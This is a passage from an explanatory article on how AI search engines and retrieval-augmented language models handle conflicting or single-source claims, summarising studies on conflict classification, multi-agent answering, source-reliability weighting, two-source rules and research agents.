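Allaham and Diakopoulos also found that about 59% of the cited websites outside the 25 most popular appeared only once in all the answers. Weighted voting compares a source with others on many questions, so it would have little data on a site with only a few pages. The engine might have no record at all for a personal website like Germain's.

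### Wording the answer when sources disagree

Once an engine has several sources, the right wording depends on how they relate to one another. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts examine Google results for 458 questions and classify any disagreements. They then tested whether models responded in the way they considered appropriate. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, first with an ordinary prompt and then when the model had to identify the type of disagreement before answering:

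| How the sources relate | Appropriate answer | Ordinary prompt | Type identified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | State the answer plainly | 78% | 75% |
| They give different answers that can all be true | Combine the answers | 83% | 83% |
| They disagree about an opinion or a research finding | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36% | 73% |
| Some are outdated or false | Give the current, correct answer | 74% | 76% |

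With an ordinary prompt, the model described a real disagreement properly only about a third of the time. It usually gave one side or strongly favoured one, which makes a contested claim sound settled. Asking it to name the type of disagreement before answering doubled its success rate, and giving it the correct type raised the rate to 88%. The drawback was slightly more unnecessary hedging when the sources agreed.

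This scheme has no category for a claim that only one page makes. Cattan and colleagues don't count a page as disagreeing if it covers the subject but doesn't answer the question. If one page answers and nine don't, there is no conflict under the scheme, so the appropriate response is a plain answer with no sign of uncertainty. An engine could therefore get full marks for presenting Germain's hot-dog ranking as fact. To fix this, the scheme would need to distinguish claims that independent sources agree on from claims that only one source makes.

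A model can also overlook an answer that few pages support. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tried to prevent this by having a separate copy of the model answer from each page. Another model summarises the answers, and the copies can then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. In their example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false page gives 1998. The summary should keep 1963 and 1956 and drop 1998.

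The method's advantage over putting all the pages in one prompt varied. On questions with one right answer and some false pages, it raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 27.3% to 43.1%. A harder set mixed ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant pages, and a response had to include every correct answer and no false one. On that set, the score rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. All the methods did worse as the researchers added more false pages. Using separate readers keeps a common answer from outweighing a rare one at the start, but if a false page appeared in five copies, five readers would still argue for its answer in the discussion.

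Pointing out conflicts between sources can help a model correct itself. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions using ten Google results, then used a tool to show them where the pages disagreed and asked them to answer again. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. Telling the model to weigh the evidence, without pointing out specific conflicts, produced about half of that gain. On questions where the tool found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

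Accuracy again barely changed when another model, gpt-oss-20b, was asked to rate how trustworthy each page was before answering. It rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, about one more right answer in nearly 800 questions. This was only a quick trial, and the model judged trustworthiness itself instead of looking at how often each source had been right. Better estimates of reliability might still help, but the result suggests that a model's own ratings can't replace them.

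### When a second source is wrong, missing or too expensive

Checking an answer against several sources can make it worse. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, and it first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. When the tool pointed out that several authoritative-looking pages said otherwise, the model changed its answer to match them. Those pages may have copied a common simplification from one another, or their writers may all have made the same mistake. In either case, looking for more pages would probably have reinforced the wrong answer.

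Strictly requiring two sources would also reject many true claims. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, half of the true claims came from only one source, and a rule requiring two accepted 50% of the true claims. When 80% of the true claims came from only one source, it accepted 22%. The rule ignored source quality, so it would have rejected even an entry in an official register if there was no second source. The number of sources is better used as one part of the evidence than as a test that every claim must pass.

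Some claims have only one source because they are new or of local interest. Hwang and colleagues' method judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the posts from the news account. They attribute the difference to a shortage of other sources on recent events, and expect similar problems with specialised subjects.

The absence of a second source may mean very little. If a village newspaper reports that the village hall has closed for repairs, probably nobody else has written about it. But if one website reports that a company has 28 million barrels of oil storage around the world, the lack of any other mention is a reason to doubt the claim. An engine would therefore have to estimate whether other sources should exist, which none of these methods does.

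Checking also takes time and money. The AI Overviews in the 2026 audit had about 13 claims and eight links each, so comparing every claim with every linked page would take about 104 comparisons per answer, not counting any search for new sources. Liu and colleagues' tool took nearly ten seconds per test case. A company could shorten the wait by running many comparisons at once, but it would still have to pay for them all.

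A system can compare several sources without consulting every one available. When Hwang and colleagues simulated 1,000 sources, consulting all of them took 1,000 calls to a language model for each question. Consulting only the four most reliable sources with relevant information cut this to about nine calls, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. An engine could also reserve the full check for claims that are surprising or could do harm, such as a drug dose, and skip it for claims such as a film's release date.

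Cattan and colleagues' findings offer some support for checking selectively, because their experts identified misinformation in the search results for only five of the 458 questions. But the experts were looking for false pages that conflicted with other pages, so they wouldn't have counted a false claim that no other page contradicted, whether it appeared on one page or on all of them.

### Do research agents that read many pages do better?

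Several companies offer research agents, which search repeatedly and read many pages before writing a report. Reading more pages gives an agent more chances to find a second source, or one that contradicts the first. But none of the experiments described here measured whether research agents present fewer single-source claims as settled. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied the number of pages or sources a model uses.

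More pages don't help if they all contain the same information. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models between one and five copies of a document. Whether exact or paraphrased, the copies barely changed the answers' accuracy, apart from small gains for the smallest model and a few small losses for others.

Separate sources helped in Hwang and colleagues' simulation. Their method answered 59.7% of questions correctly with five sources, 74.4% with ten when it consulted all of them, and 78.0% with 1,000. Some of the early gain came from finding an answer at all, since each source had only a 60% chance of covering a question. The researchers also built the sources to be separate, and an agent can't assume that web pages are. An agent that read 50 articles based on one press release would be in a situation closer to the experiment with copies.

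An agent may have an advantage over a single search because it can trace a claim back through its sources, as Adrianne Jeffries did with Google's answer about Ku Klux Klan presidents. The agent could open the pages an article cites, then the pages those cite, until it reached one that cited nobody else. If the articles say where they got their information, this would identify some reworked press releases that comparing names and numbers misses.
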